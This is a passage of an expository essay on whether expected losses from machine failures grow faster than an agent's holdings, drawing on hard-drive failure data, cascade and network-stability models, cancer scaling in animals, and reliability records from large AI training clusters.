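The figure for the first three days is based on only 107 failures and is probably too low, because Backblaze's software misses drives that fail on their first day. The drop after eight years is also based on little data, and may reflect which models were still in service by then. After adjusting for differences between models, Amer and Long estimate that the hazard keeps rising, from about 1 percent a year at age one to 2.1 percent at age five and 3.1 percent at age ten.

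The curve also moves over time. Backblaze's *Are Hard Drives Getting Better?* (2025) compares three snapshots of the company's fleet. In 2013 the failure rate peaked at 13.7 percent, for drives a little over three years old. In 2021 the peak was 14.2 percent, at nearly eight years, and in 2025 it was 4.25 percent, at just over ten years.

A constant failure rate is sometimes a reasonable approximation for these drives, although it is wrong. Amer and Long found that the failure rate hardly varied with age in the data from 2015 to 2021, and rose clearly with age only from 2022, as the fleet got older. A bathtub curve with fixed settings, often used in storage simulations, did much worse, predicting 2.4 times as many failures as occurred.

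Ageing alone doesn't make loss grow faster than holdings. If an agent adds the same number of machines each year, its holdings settle at that number times the machines' average life in years, however much individual lifetimes vary. With 100 new machines a year and an average life of 20 years, the agent again holds 2,000 machines and loses a twentieth of them each year.

Ageing can, however, make an agent with growing holdings underestimate its future losses. Suppose every machine lasts exactly 20 years and the agent buys 10 percent more machines each year. Most of its machines are then young, and only about 1.7 percent fail each year. If purchases stop growing, that share rises to 5 percent over the next two decades. The increase comes from the fleet's greater age, though an observer might attribute it to the fleet's size.

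### Replacing and maintaining

Whether to replace a working machine early depends on how its chance of failure changes with age. In this example, a planned replacement costs 1 and an unexpected failure costs 5, including the new machine. If the machine has a 5 percent chance of failing each year regardless of age, waiting for it to fail costs an average of 0.25 a year, while replacing it after four years costs 0.47. Early replacement wastes money here because the new machine is no more reliable than the old one. If the chance of failure instead jumps to 40 percent a year after the fourth year, waiting costs 0.87 a year, while replacing at four years still costs 0.47.

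Maintenance is meant to lower the failure rate of the machines the agent already has. If it cuts yearly losses from 5 to 2.5 percent, an agent with n machines needs to buy 0.025n fewer replacements a year. Maintenance is then worthwhile if maintaining each machine for a year costs less than 2.5 percent of the price of a new one. Since n cancels out, the choice between maintaining and replacing doesn't depend on how many machines the agent has either.

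Backblaze does both. In early 2026 it traced some failures to a mechanical fault that appeared when drives were switched off and on, so it restarted the affected systems less often. Most drives also report warning signs, such as unreadable sectors. In Amer and Long's data, drives with a warning failed at a rate of 16.3 percent a year, compared with 0.4 percent for the rest. Backblaze removes drives because of these warnings and counts the removals as failures, which explains part of the difference. About 24 percent of failures came without any warning.

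Many more drives leave Backblaze's fleet in working order than fail. By mid-2026, about 32,000 had failed and 120,000 had left without being recorded as failures, so failures made up only about a fifth of the drives lost. Nearly all of the 120,000 left in batches of at least 20 of the same model on the same day. Backblaze says it sometimes retires drives that still perform well, to manage risk and make room for growth.

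### When the fraction would not stay constant

If owning more drives made each one more likely to fail, the fraction failing each year should tend to rise as a fleet grows. In Amer and Long's data, Backblaze's fleet grew almost tenfold between 2014 and 2025, while yearly failures only doubled, from 2,134 to 4,308. The fraction failing each year fell from 6.4 to 1.4 percent. One unreliable Seagate model dominated the failures in 2014 and later drives were better, so the fall doesn't show that a larger fleet makes drives safer. But any harmful effect of size was too small to outweigh the improvement in the drives.

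For the fraction to stay constant, each new machine must be as reliable as the existing ones and must leave their failure rates unchanged. New machines could raise those rates by straining the cooling, as in the earlier example. Siemroth and Park (2026), in *Are There Manufacturer Differences in Hard-Drive Reliability?*, find that hotter drives fail more often. The fraction would also rise if the agent had to put new machines in harsher places, if repair capacity fell behind, or if one failure could stop many machines, as happens in clusters that train AI models. It could fall if a larger agent learned from more failures which machine models to avoid.

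## How expected loss can outgrow holdings

When each new machine is as reliable as the old ones, the fraction that breaks can rise with the number of machines only if they affect one another. A group of n machines contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could do so, which is 4,950 pairs for 100 machines and 499,500 for 1,000.

Suppose any two machines have a 1 in 100,000 chance of colliding in a year, and a collision destroys one of them. An agent with 1,000 machines then expects to lose about 5 a year, or 0.5 percent. An agent with 10,000 expects to lose about 500, or 5 percent. Neyer's claim that monitoring gets harder as an agent grows would follow in the same way if the agent had to watch every pair.

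But this calculation assumes that every machine can collide with every other. If each can collide only with the 20 nearest to it, n machines form 10n possible colliding pairs, and the expected loss is again proportional to n. The formula gives the largest possible number of interactions, and the agent has a good deal of control over how many of them happen.

Interactions can also prevent losses. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports 260 experiments with AI agents that worked alone or in teams of up to four. Teams whose members never communicated scored 17.2 on a measure of how far errors spread through the work, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator and 1 for a single agent. But teams failed at only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. The coordinated teams used nearly four times as many tokens, the small units of text that language models process,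 as a single agent. They did 81 percent better than a single agent at financial analysis and 50 percent worse at planning in the game Minecraft.

Teams of four are too small to show how errors grow with team size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which performance levelled off or fell as more AI agents joined. Hamann and Reina (2020), in *Scalability in Computing and Robotics*, describe the same problem in groups of processors and robots, but add that in some well-coordinated systems, performance rises faster than size.

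### Chains of failure

One failure can cause others, which cause more. If each failure causes R further failures on average, the expected total from one initial failure is 1 + R + R² + ..., which equals 1/(1 − R) as long as R is below 1. The total is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. Engineers use this kind of model, a branching process, to estimate the size of blackouts. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) explains that the outages always die out when R is below 1.

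Cascades make expected loss grow faster than holdings only if R, the average number of further failures each failure directly causes, rises with the number of machines. This happens when each machine can break more of the others as holdings grow. If R is 0.5 at every size, cascades roughly double the agent's losses whether it owns a hundred machines or a million, so loss stays proportional to holdings.

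Suppose each failure has one chance in 20,000 of breaking any given other machine. With 10,000 machines, R is about 0.5 and an initial failure leads to about 2 failures in total, including itself. With 18,000 machines, R is 0.9 and the total is about 10. The larger fleet also has 1.8 times as many initial failures, so it loses about nine times as many machines.

At 20,000 machines R reaches 1, and the formula no longer applies. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) describes a simple branching model in which most cascades are small when R is exactly 1, but a few are enormous. When R is above 1, a cascade in the model typically either stays small or takes out much of the system. With 30,000 machines in the example, R is 1.5, and a single failure has a 58 percent chance of starting a cascade that breaks about 58 percent of the fleet.

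*Does size matter?* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2014) compared simulated power grids of up to 1,600 connected nodes with the same number of nodes split into separate grids of 100. The separate grids had more blackouts, because a large grid has more sources of power and more routes for delivering it. The average blackout cut off about the same share of total demand in both cases. The connected grid therefore lost less power on average, and its expected loss grew no faster than the grid did. However, very large blackouts were much more likely in the connected grid.

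Carreras and colleagues still find a best size for a grid, because they assume that the cost of a blackout grows with the square of the power lost. They assume this because bigger blackouts probably take longer to fix. The best size depends heavily on the chance that an overloaded line fails. It is about 230 nodes when that chance is 7.5 percent and about 1,900 when it is 0.9 percent. If cost were proportional to the power lost, the connected grid would be the better choice at every size they tested. The limit on size in this study therefore comes from the high cost of the largest blackouts, not from power losses growing faster than the grid.

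### May's stability condition

In 1972 the ecologist Robert May published a more general argument against large systems. According to *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026), May was partly attacking the common view that ecosystems are intricate because intricacy keeps them stable.

May considered n species near a balance point. Each species, if left alone, returns to its normal numbers at a rate d after a disturbance. A fraction C of the pairs affect each other, with random strengths that average zero and have a standard deviation of σ. As Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, states the result, the system is stable if

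d > σ√(nC)

The product nC is roughly the number of other species that affect each species. Random effects partly cancel out, so their combined strength grows with the square root of that number. If d is 1, σ is 0.1 and C is 0.2, the system is stable up to 500 species. Beyond that, some small disturbances grow instead of fading. We can't infer from May's condition how much would then be lost, because the system might collapse or just settle into a different balance.

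The condition also depends on size only through nC. If each part interacts with 20 others no matter how large the system gets, the right-hand side stays at 0.1 × √20, or about 0.45, and the system remains stable.

The limit also depends on how species interact. Thorne describes a later result by Allesina and Tang for pairs in which one species gains and the other loses, such as predator and prey. The condition becomes d > σ√(nC)(1 + ρ), where ρ is a negative number that measures how closely the two effects mirror each other. If ρ is −0.5, the limit in the example rises from 500 species to 2,000.

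Thorne also gives a test for particular systems rather than random ones. A system is stable if the combined imbalances between partners are too weak to overcome even the slowest part's tendency to return to normal. Strong interactions don't make a system unstable if they are evenly matched. Rainforests tend to be steadier than sparse arctic communities, which is also a problem for the simple version of May's argument. *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems* (2024) makes this point and shows that even some random systems become more stable as they grow.

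### Systems that depend on each other

A power station needs computers to control it, and the computers need power. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) studies two networks that rely on each other in this way. Each node has a partner in the other network, and it works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network.

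Suppose some power stations fail. Their computers stop, and so do any stations that the failures have cut off from the main grid. Losing those computers may split the computer network, which stops more computers and therefore more power stations. The process continues until the remaining nodes form a single working cluster in both networks, or until almost nothing works.

A single random network in which each node has four links on average keeps a large working cluster until about 75 percent of its nodes have failed. When two such networks depend on each other, the limit is about 39 percent. The collapse is also sudden, with about 31 percent of the nodes still working just before the limit and almost none just after it. Nodes with many links make a single network more robust, but they become a weakness when networks depend on each other, because such a node may depend on a partner with few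 links.

None of these percentages depends on the size of the networks. A larger pair only has a sharper limit, with less random variation in the outcome on either side of it. So Buldyrev and colleagues show that dependence makes a system fragile, not that size does. Growth would cause this fragility only if an agent linked its systems more tightly as it acquired more of them.

A few links between networks are useful. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, simulated networks whose overloaded nodes pass their load to their neighbours. Links between two networks let each send excess load to the other. Raising the chance that a node has such a link from 0.05 to 7.5 percent cut the risk of a large cascade within one network by 70 percent. Adding more links raised the risk again. Links also made larger cascades possible across the two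 networks combined, so an agent that owned both networks might want fewer links than an agent that owned only one.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a critique of the theory, describes interactive complexity as the potential for parts to interact in ways that nobody planned or expected. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part quickly reaches the rest. Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators had little time to understand what was going wrong.

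A small chemical plant can have both properties, while a warehouse with a million spare hard drives has neither, so Perrow's theory is not mainly about size. It also gives no failure rates for calculating a loss. But it suggests a limit to what careful design can achieve, because extra safeguards make a system more complex and can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

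### The best size when loss is superlinear

Suppose an agent gains v from each unit it holds, and its expected loss from N units is cN^β. Its net gain is then vN − cN^β. One more unit adds v to the gain and about βcN^(β−1) to the loss. If β is above 1, the agent should stop growing where these are equal, which gives

best N = (v/(βc))^(1/(β−1))

With β = 2, v = 1 and c = 0.001, the best size is 500 units. The agent expects to lose 250 of them, and at 1,000 units it would expect to lose everything. Breakage limits this agent's size, but more reliable machines raise the limit. If better engineering makes c ten times smaller, the best size rises to 5,000 units.

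If β is 1, loss is proportional to holdings, so no intermediate size is best. As before, the agent should hold either as much as it can or nothing, depending on whether v is larger than c.

The best size is very sensitive to β. With v and c as before, lowering β from 2 to 1.5 raises the best size from 500 to about 444,000, and at that lower β, cutting c tenfold multiplies the best size by a hundred. At the best size, the agent loses a fraction 1/β of what it gains, which is half when β is 2 and two-thirds when β is 1.5. An agent with superlinear losses might therefore keep growing long after the losses looked alarming. Showing that loss is superlinear is only a small part of an argument that a real agent would stay small.

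### Losses that reach a ceiling

The formula can't hold at every size, because an agent can't lose more machines than it has. With β = 2 and c = 0.001, the expected loss from 2,000 machines would be 4,000. The growth in losses has to slow down at some point, and the effect on the best size depends on where that point is.

Suppose the loss follows the formula up to 600 units, where it reaches 60 percent, and then stays at 60 percent because cascades never spread further. The agent keeps 250 units out of 500, 240 out of 600 and 400 out of 1,000. Holding 500 units is better than holding between 500 and 625, but anything above 625 is better still, so an agent that could get past that range should do so.

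The outcome is different if the fraction lost keeps rising toward 100 percent. Suppose every machine now has the fire hazard from the earlier example, a 1 percent chance a year of starting a fire that destroys all the machines. The expected number of survivors among N machines is N × 0.99^N. Going from 10 machines to 20 raises the expected loss from about 1 to 3.6, so the loss grows almost quadratically at first. The expected number of survivors peaks at about 37, when there are about 100 machines, and falls to 0.04 when there are 1,000.

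Losses can exceed the holdings if the fire also destroys the agent, because the agent then loses whatever it would have gained in later years. Let F be the value of that future, measured in machines. The agent now wants to maximize (N + F) × 0.99^N, and the best number of machines is about 100 − F. It should hold only about 40 machines if its future is worth 60, and none if its future is worth more than 100.

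### Splitting holdings into modules

An agent could also put its machines in different buildings. If it divides 1,000 of these fire-prone machines equally among ten buildings, and fires never spread between buildings, about 366 survive on average, compared with 0.04 in a single building. If each machine has its own shed, 990 survive on average. The best size of 100 therefore limits how many machines should share a building, not how many buildings the agent should own. Moving the agent itself elsewhere would protect its future too.

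In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon (1962) made a similar point with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Both make watches with 1,000 parts, and both have to put down their work whenever the phone rings. When Tempus does this, the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, combines these into groups of a hundred, and then combines those into a watch, so an interruption ruins only the group Hora is working on.

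If the chance of an interruption is 1 percent for each part added, Tempus finishes about 43 watches per million attempts, while Hora finishes nine out of ten groups. Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long to make a watch, though an exact calculation gives about 2,000. If the watches had 2,000 parts, Tempus would take more than 20,000 times as long as before, while Hora would take about twice as long.

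Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if its modules interact only weakly. In the short run each module behaves almost independently of the rest, and in the long run it depends on them only in a general way. Simon's example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles. Heating one cubicle soon warms the others in the same room, but the rest of the building takes days to catch up. Simon says such systems are common in nature and that systems in which everything affects everything else about equally are rare.

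The same example shows the limits of weak links, because the whole building does eventually reach one temperature. Modules help most when the agent can notice and fix a problem before it spreads. They may also mean giving up some of the advantages of size, as with the separate power grids that had more blackouts. Carreras and his co-authors suggest a compromise in which weak links join tightly connected regions. Splitting isn't always possible. When thousands of chips work in step on a single computation, for example, one failure can stop them all, and the lost computing time can grow with the square of the number of chips.

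### Why large animals survive

Animals are a useful test because the largest have far more parts than the smallest. Their energy use, a rough measure of upkeep, usually grows more slowly than their mass. Under the standard rule, described in the drug-development review *Beyond Body Weight*, energy use grows with mass to the power of 0.75. An animal 10,000 times as heavy as another then uses only 1,000 times as much energy, or a tenth as much per kilogram. *The Relevance of Time in Biological Scaling* disputes that any single exponent applies to all species, but gives averages that usually fall between about two-thirds and 1.

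An agent whose upkeep grew this slowly would have a minimum worthwhile size but no best size. If each of its N units produced 1 and total upkeep took 2N^0.75, its holdings would be a net burden below 16 units, and each unit added above 16 would increase the net gain.

Cancer is more like the fire hazard, since a single faulty cell can eventually kill the whole animal. If each cell has the same small chance p of turning cancerous, the chance that at least one of C cells does so is 1 − (1 − p)^C. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, uses one in a million as an illustrative value of p. At that value, an animal with 10,000 cells would have a 1 percent risk of cancer, and one with three million cells would have a 95 percent risk.

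The epidemiologist Richard Peto noticed that real animals don't fit this pattern. Humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, but don't get anywhere near that much more cancer. This mismatch became known as Peto's paradox.

In *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) reject the paradox because they found, in post-mortem records for 263 species, that larger species get more cancer. Simons replies that the increase is far too small to remove the paradox. In Butler's data, cancer rises from about 2.5 percent to about 7 percent of animals while body mass increases roughly 3,000-fold. In *Paradoxical indeed*, Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) make the same objection, pointing out that Peto expected risk to grow with the number of cells.

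In *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, Lynch (2025) thinks Butler's results refute a strict version of the paradox, in which size makes no difference, but not a looser version, in which large animals get less cancer than their size would suggest. The argument here depends only on the looser version. Lynch gives a cancer prevalence of about 4.5 percent for both elephants and rock hyraxes, their closest living relatives, although an elephant weighs about 1,300 times as much as a hyrax.

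Large animals seem to manage this through differences in their biology. Elephants have about 20 copies of TP53, a gene that suppresses tumours. Bowhead whales are unusually good at repairing their DNA. Paniagua and Joyce (2026), in *Insights into a long life without cancer*, describe this ability as a key reason for the whales' long lives and resistance to cancer. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis*, a study of dog breeds, reports that the number of mutations that build up in body cells varies only about threefold across mammals, while body mass varies 40,000-fold.

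Within a single species, where the design is nearly the same, cancer risk does rise with size. Larger dog breeds die of cancer more often, and taller people are more likely to get it. The contrast with comparisons across species is probably the best evidence on whether superlinear loss comes from size or design. Adding more of the same parts to the same design raises the risk, and a better design can remove most of the increase.

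Species that grew large without the better design may have died out, so the surviving large animals don't show that it comes automatically with size. Compton and colleagues warn that when a species gets bigger quickly, its defences against cancer may take time to catch up. An agent could redesign itself much faster than species evolve, but it could also grow much faster, and it would need to make the changes before the extra size became dangerous.

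## What AI computing clusters show about failure at scale

Clusters of AI chips are a better test of superlinear loss than animals are, because a cluster's owners log most failures and can change the design as it grows.

A company that trains a large language model divides the work among thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. A server usually holds eight of them. In each short training step, every chip processes its share of the data and computes a gradient, a list of small adjustments to the model. The chips then combine their gradients, and all of them apply the result before starting the next step. If one chip fails, the others can't finish the step. In ordinary synchronized training, the whole job then stops and restarts from the last saved copy of the model.

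### Why lost work grows with the square of the job

Suppose each chip interrupts the job f times per hour of running, on average, and the job needs r hours to recover each time. With N chips there are fN interruptions per hour of running, and each one idles N chips for r hours. For every hour of running, the job therefore loses

fN × rN = frN² chip-hours

The number of failures is only proportional to N. The lost work is quadratic because each failure stops everything.

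Meta's training run for its Llama 3 model gives a real value for f. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips. That is one every 3.1 hours, although the rate per chip was only about one every six years. If recovery takes 15 minutes, including any work the chips have to repeat, the job loses about 7 percent of its time. With 100,000 equally reliable chips, an interruption would come after every 30 minutes of running, and the job would lose a third of its time.

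The 15-minute figure is a reasonable assumption. Meta's run spent over 90 percent of its time on useful training, so the average interruption can't have taken much more than 20 minutes.

In this calculation, six times as many chips lose about 27 times as many chip-hours. Losses would be 37 times as large if they grew with the square of the job's size, but chips waiting for a restart don't cause further interruptions. The job does as much useful work as N/(1 + frN) chips that never fail. This amount rises with N but never exceeds 1/(fr), which is about 203,000 chips here. At 100,000 chips, the job does the work of 67,000 chips that never fail, and an extra chip adds less than half a chip's work. Returns therefore diminish, but there is no best size unless chips cost something to keep.

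### How often chips fail

All of this assumes that a chip in a large job is as reliable as a chip in a small one. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, using 11 months of records from two Meta clusters, covering 4 million jobs. For jobs with more than 32 chips, the average time between failures fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of chips, up to the largest jobs in the data, at about 4,000 chips. They project 1.8 hours between failures at 16,384 chips and 14 minutes at 131,072. They also observe that large jobs fail more often and lose more work each time, so the useful work lost grows with the square of job size.

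Other reports cover a wider range of sizes. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, gives figures for two older models, BLOOM and OPT. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 chips. *SIGMA* (2025) covers a Microsoft cluster built from a new type of chip, which had 5.5 disruptions a day at first. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report on Meta's more recent training jobs. Converting all of these to a common rate, with eight chips to a server, gives the following:

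| Cluster or job | Chips | Failures per 1,000 servers per day |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 3 to 6 |
| Lablup | 504 | 4.9 |
| OPT | 992 | over 23 |
| *SIGMA*, early months | about 1,600 | about 28 |
| Kokolis and colleagues, first cluster | jobs of over 128 | 6.5 |
| Kokolis and colleagues, second cluster | jobs of over 128 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.8 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | about 32,000 | 2.3 |
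| Salpekar and colleagues | 100,000 | 6.4 |

The comparison is rough because the reports count different things as failures, but the rate per server does not rise steadily with size between 384 and 32,000 chips. New hardware and the passage of time seem to matter more than size. In the first of the two clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied, the rate varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 within a year as bugs and bad network links came and went.

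The last row is harder to interpret. It is based on a reported failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 chips, but the failure rate per chip at 32,000 chips would imply one about every 50 minutes. If the 18-minute figure is right, each chip was nearly three times as likely to cause a failure in the larger cluster. But Salpekar and colleagues call it an estimate in one place and production data in another, and one figure isn't enough to separate the effect of size from that of different hardware or software.

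Failures also concentrate in a few bad machines. Kokolis and colleagues identified 40 "lemon" servers, between 1 and 2 percent of each cluster, that kept failing after passing the usual health checks. Removing them cut the share of large jobs that failed from 14 to 4 percent. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. An average failure rate therefore overstates how often a typical server fails.

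### Losing less time to each failure

The owner of a cluster can reduce r as well as f. The basic method is checkpointing, which means saving a copy of the model and the state of its training at regular intervals. Saving takes time, but a job that saves rarely has more work to repeat after a failure. If each save takes w minutes and failures come every M minutes on average, then saving every t minutes wastes a fraction of roughly

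w/t + t/(2M)

of the job's time. The first term is the time spent saving. The second is repeated work, because a failure comes halfway between two saves on average. The total is smallest when t = √(2wM), a result known as the Young–Daly formula.

At Llama 3's failure rate, a job that takes five minutes to save should save every 43 minutes, and it still wastes 23 percent of its time, not counting restarts. If saving takes ten seconds, the best interval is about 8 minutes and the waste falls to 4 percent. If the job uses the best interval at every size, the fraction of time wasted grows with the square root of N, so the total waste grows as N^1.5 instead of N².

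ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has almost eliminated this part of the loss. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ByteRobust that saves after every training step and slows training by less than 0.9 percent. It copies the data when the network is otherwise idle and stores a backup in another machine's memory. A three-month job on 9,600 chips spent up to 97 percent of its time on useful training.

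ByteRobust also avoids long searches for the cause of a failure. When a job hangs, it compares what each machine was doing and replaces the whole group that looks odd. This may remove eight machines when only one or two are faulty, but a search would leave thousands of chips idle. Replacements come from a pool of standby machines that have already passed their checks. A job on 128 machines needs two standbys to cover 99 percent of cases, and a job on 1,024 needs four. The larger job needs fewer spares per machine, as is usual when failures are independent.

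Recovery also improved at Microsoft and Meta. *SIGMA* reports that the average recovery time at Microsoft fell from 2.5 hours to under 10 minutes. Meta's job on 32,000 chips lost only 3 to 5 percent of its time, although it was twice the size of the Llama 3 run. At the failure rate in the table, that is a loss of five to eight minutes per interruption. Up to this size, engineers reduced f and r faster than N grew.

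### Above 100,000 chips

Recovery gets slower as a job grows. Salpekar and colleagues found that reconnecting 16,000 chips took 17 seconds and reconnecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds. The whole restart took up to 10 minutes at the larger size. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart leaves 8 minutes for training, or 44 percent of the time.

If r grows with N, a synchronized job does have a best size. At the Llama 3 failure rate, if recovery takes 15 minutes at 100,000 chips and grows in proportion to the number of chips, useful work peaks at about 142,000 chips. A job with 200,000 chips would do no more useful work than one with 100,000, and an even larger job would do less.

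Meta's new method lets most chips keep working when one fails by splitting a job into 12 copies of the model, called replicas, each on about 8,000 chips. When a chip fails, only its replica restarts, while the other 11 continue after a short pause. The returning replica copies the current model from a healthy replica and contributes a gradient of zero for one step, after which all the replicas match again.

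Salpekar and colleagues calculate that this raises useful time at 100,000 chips from 44 to 80 percent. The calculation assumes that each failure stalls the whole job for three minutes and that one replica is missing for another seven. It relies on one test with 98,000 chips, in which they deliberately killed one replica. The pauses in that test totaled nearly five minutes, which would put useful time at about 72 percent. The three-minute figure seems to depend on two fixes they had not yet tried at full size. In smaller experiments with 256 chips, replicas dropping out and coming back did not significantly affect the quality of the finished model.

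With replicas, a restart idles about 8,000 chips regardless of the job's size, so the loss from restarts is proportional to N. The short pause still stops every chip, so the loss from pauses grows with the square of N. Even when 80 percent of the time is useful, pauses account for more than four-fifths of the loss.

In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a cluster of 600,000 chips with a failure every five minutes and restarts that take an hour. A job that relied on checkpoints alone made almost no progress. They also tried ordinary replication, in which several groups of chips do the same calculations so that the job can continue if one group fails. This works, but with three groups it takes three times as much computing.

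SPARe assigns each piece of work to several groups, in a different order for each group. A group usually does its extra pieces only when another group has failed, and the system reorders the remaining work after failures. Average computing stays at two to three times the minimum, even with 20 groups assigned to each piece. Jobs finished 40 to 50 percent sooner than with the best ordinary replication, but still took 2.3 to 2.9 times as long as they would have without failures. The 600,000 chips therefore did as much work as roughly 205,000 to 256,000 chips that never failed.

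In these clusters, therefore, breakdowns increase in proportion to the number of chips, but lost computing time increases faster. The faster increase comes from making chips wait for one another, so it depends on the size of the job and not on how many chips the owner has. If Meta had used its 16,384 chips for 2,048 separate eight-chip jobs, with the same failure rate and a 15-minute recovery, it would have lost about 16 chip-hours a day, compared with about 29,000 for the single job. But small jobs can't train one very large model in a few weeks, so an owner who wants to do that has to accept some waiting.

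Jobs that share a cluster can also interfere with each other. Kokolis and colleagues describe a 1,024-chip job that failed and restarted 35 times. Because it had high priority, it pushed other jobs off their chips 548 times. In the first cluster, displaced jobs accounted for 16 percent of the work lost to hardware failures.

### Faults that do not stop the job

A chip that slows down can do more harm than one that fails, because the others wait for it at every step. Lablup cites a study of clusters with over 10,000 chips in which 59 percent of the larger jobs had slow components and took about 35 percent longer on average. Another study it cites found that slowdowns wasted 10.4 percent of all chip time, mostly because the software had divided the work unevenly.

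Losses from slow chips grow quickly at first as a job uses more chips, then level off. If each chip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being slow at any moment, a job with 1,000 chips has about a 10 percent chance of containing at least one slow chip, and a job with 16,384 has an 81 percent chance. If every slow chip runs at 80 percent of normal speed, a second one doesn't slow the job any further, so the job never loses more than 20 percent of its speed.

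Slow network links have a similar effect. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that slowdowns caused by congestion last an average of 72 minutes. Its software measures each link's speed during training and sends data around the slow ones. In simulations, training ran up to five times as fast as with fixed routes, but the researchers tested the complete system on only eight real chips.

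Silent data corruption is harder to deal with. A faulty chip produces a wrong number without reporting an error, and the job carries on, much as the owner of Neyer's broken gas sensor goes on trusting its readings. Error-correcting memory can repair a single wrong bit in stored data, but it misses errors made during calculation, as Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. They note that Google encountered such faults every one to two weeks with its Gemini models, and that Meta reported six in a 54-day run. This is a form of spreading damage, because the chips combine their gradients and one bad gradient can alter every copy of the model.

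To see how much harm such errors do, Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits during the training of small models on one chip. Most flips had little effect on performance. The harmful ones changed a number's exponent, which sets its size, and did most of their damage while the chip was computing gradients. The size of the gradient, normally about 2, sometimes jumped as high as 10^19. Repeating the latest step whenever an update looked suspicious largely removed the harm. They injected errors far more often than real chips produce them, so the results can't be used to estimate how much damage to expect in practice.

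Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that errors in one part of the model's attention mechanism, which determines how words influence each other, can also have lasting effects. Their method of protecting against these errors slows training by 1.7 to 6.8 percent. Both studies used models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, while the largest models have hundreds of billions or more.

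Kokolis and colleagues remark that silent corruption rarely led to complaints from users of their clusters. This is weak reassurance, since users can't complain about errors they haven't noticed. At ByteDance, the chip maker's own diagnostic tool caught only 70 percent of cases. When other checks fail, ByteRobust arranges the machines in a grid and reruns a smaller version of the job on each row, then on each column. The faulty machine is where the bad row and the bad column cross. This method assumes that only one machine is faulty and that the same kind of error recurs during the test.

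### How much repair still needs people

Some teams still restart jobs by hand. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a set of language models, says staff had to resubmit the job after every interruption. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes hardware problems almost every week on 480 chips, with four spare servers on standby.

Automatic restarts help but often fail. In Lablup's cluster, automatic retries eventually resumed training in 4 of 12 cases (33 percent), compared with 12.5 percent for manual recovery. Median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours without. Twelve cases are too few for a precise comparison, and some faults would persist after any number of restarts. Lablup also looked for early warnings in 751 measurements taken before ten chip failures, and found none that worked across the different types of failure.

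Automation does best with faults that engineers have seen before. Meta's diagnostic tool identified the faulty server in 97.8 percent of about 1,500 failures that engineers had deliberately introduced to make jobs hang. But people took several hours to several days to investigate each of 37 real interruptions involving numerical errors or silent corruption, all of which came from seven servers. *SIGMA* lists three cases of unstable training that took 4, 11 and 14 days to diagnose. A software bug caused one, and mistakes in setting up the model or its training caused the other two.

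Some problems also appear only at full size. Lablup describes a storage bottleneck that slowed a job on 60 servers but didn't show up in tests on two to four. Staff from five organisations had to pool their measurements to find it.

Most automatic recovery from hardware faults swaps a bad server for another one, and somebody still has to repair or replace the bad one. Lablup's cluster had three spares and a failure about every three days, so the spares would have run out in about ten days if every failure had disabled a server and nobody had fixed any.

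## Correlated failure and the limits of spreading risk

Spare servers protect a cluster only if they don't fail along with the servers they replace. When many parts share a cause of failure, owning thousands of them can give an agent little more protection than owning a handful.

As with the hundred machines earlier, correlation changes the spread of losses but not the average, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values whether or not the parts are independent. This assumes that each machine's chance of breaking stays at 5 percent. A new shared defect that adds to the existing failures also raises the average.

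Correlation can also change the average outcome if the agent cares about something other than the number of machines lost. If it needs just one working machine, it is practically certain to have one when failures are independent, but the chance is only 95 percent when all the machines work or fail together. If it needs all 100 at once, correlation helps, raising the chance that they all work from 0.6 percent to 95 percent. The owner of a large training job needs all its chips at once and should prefer failures to happen together, since ten chips that fail together cause one restart instead of ten.

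### The effective number of independent units

Suppose n units each have a random loss with variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation, ρ. The variance of the total is the sum of the n separate variances, plus ρσ² for each ordered pair of units. There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so

variance of total loss = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

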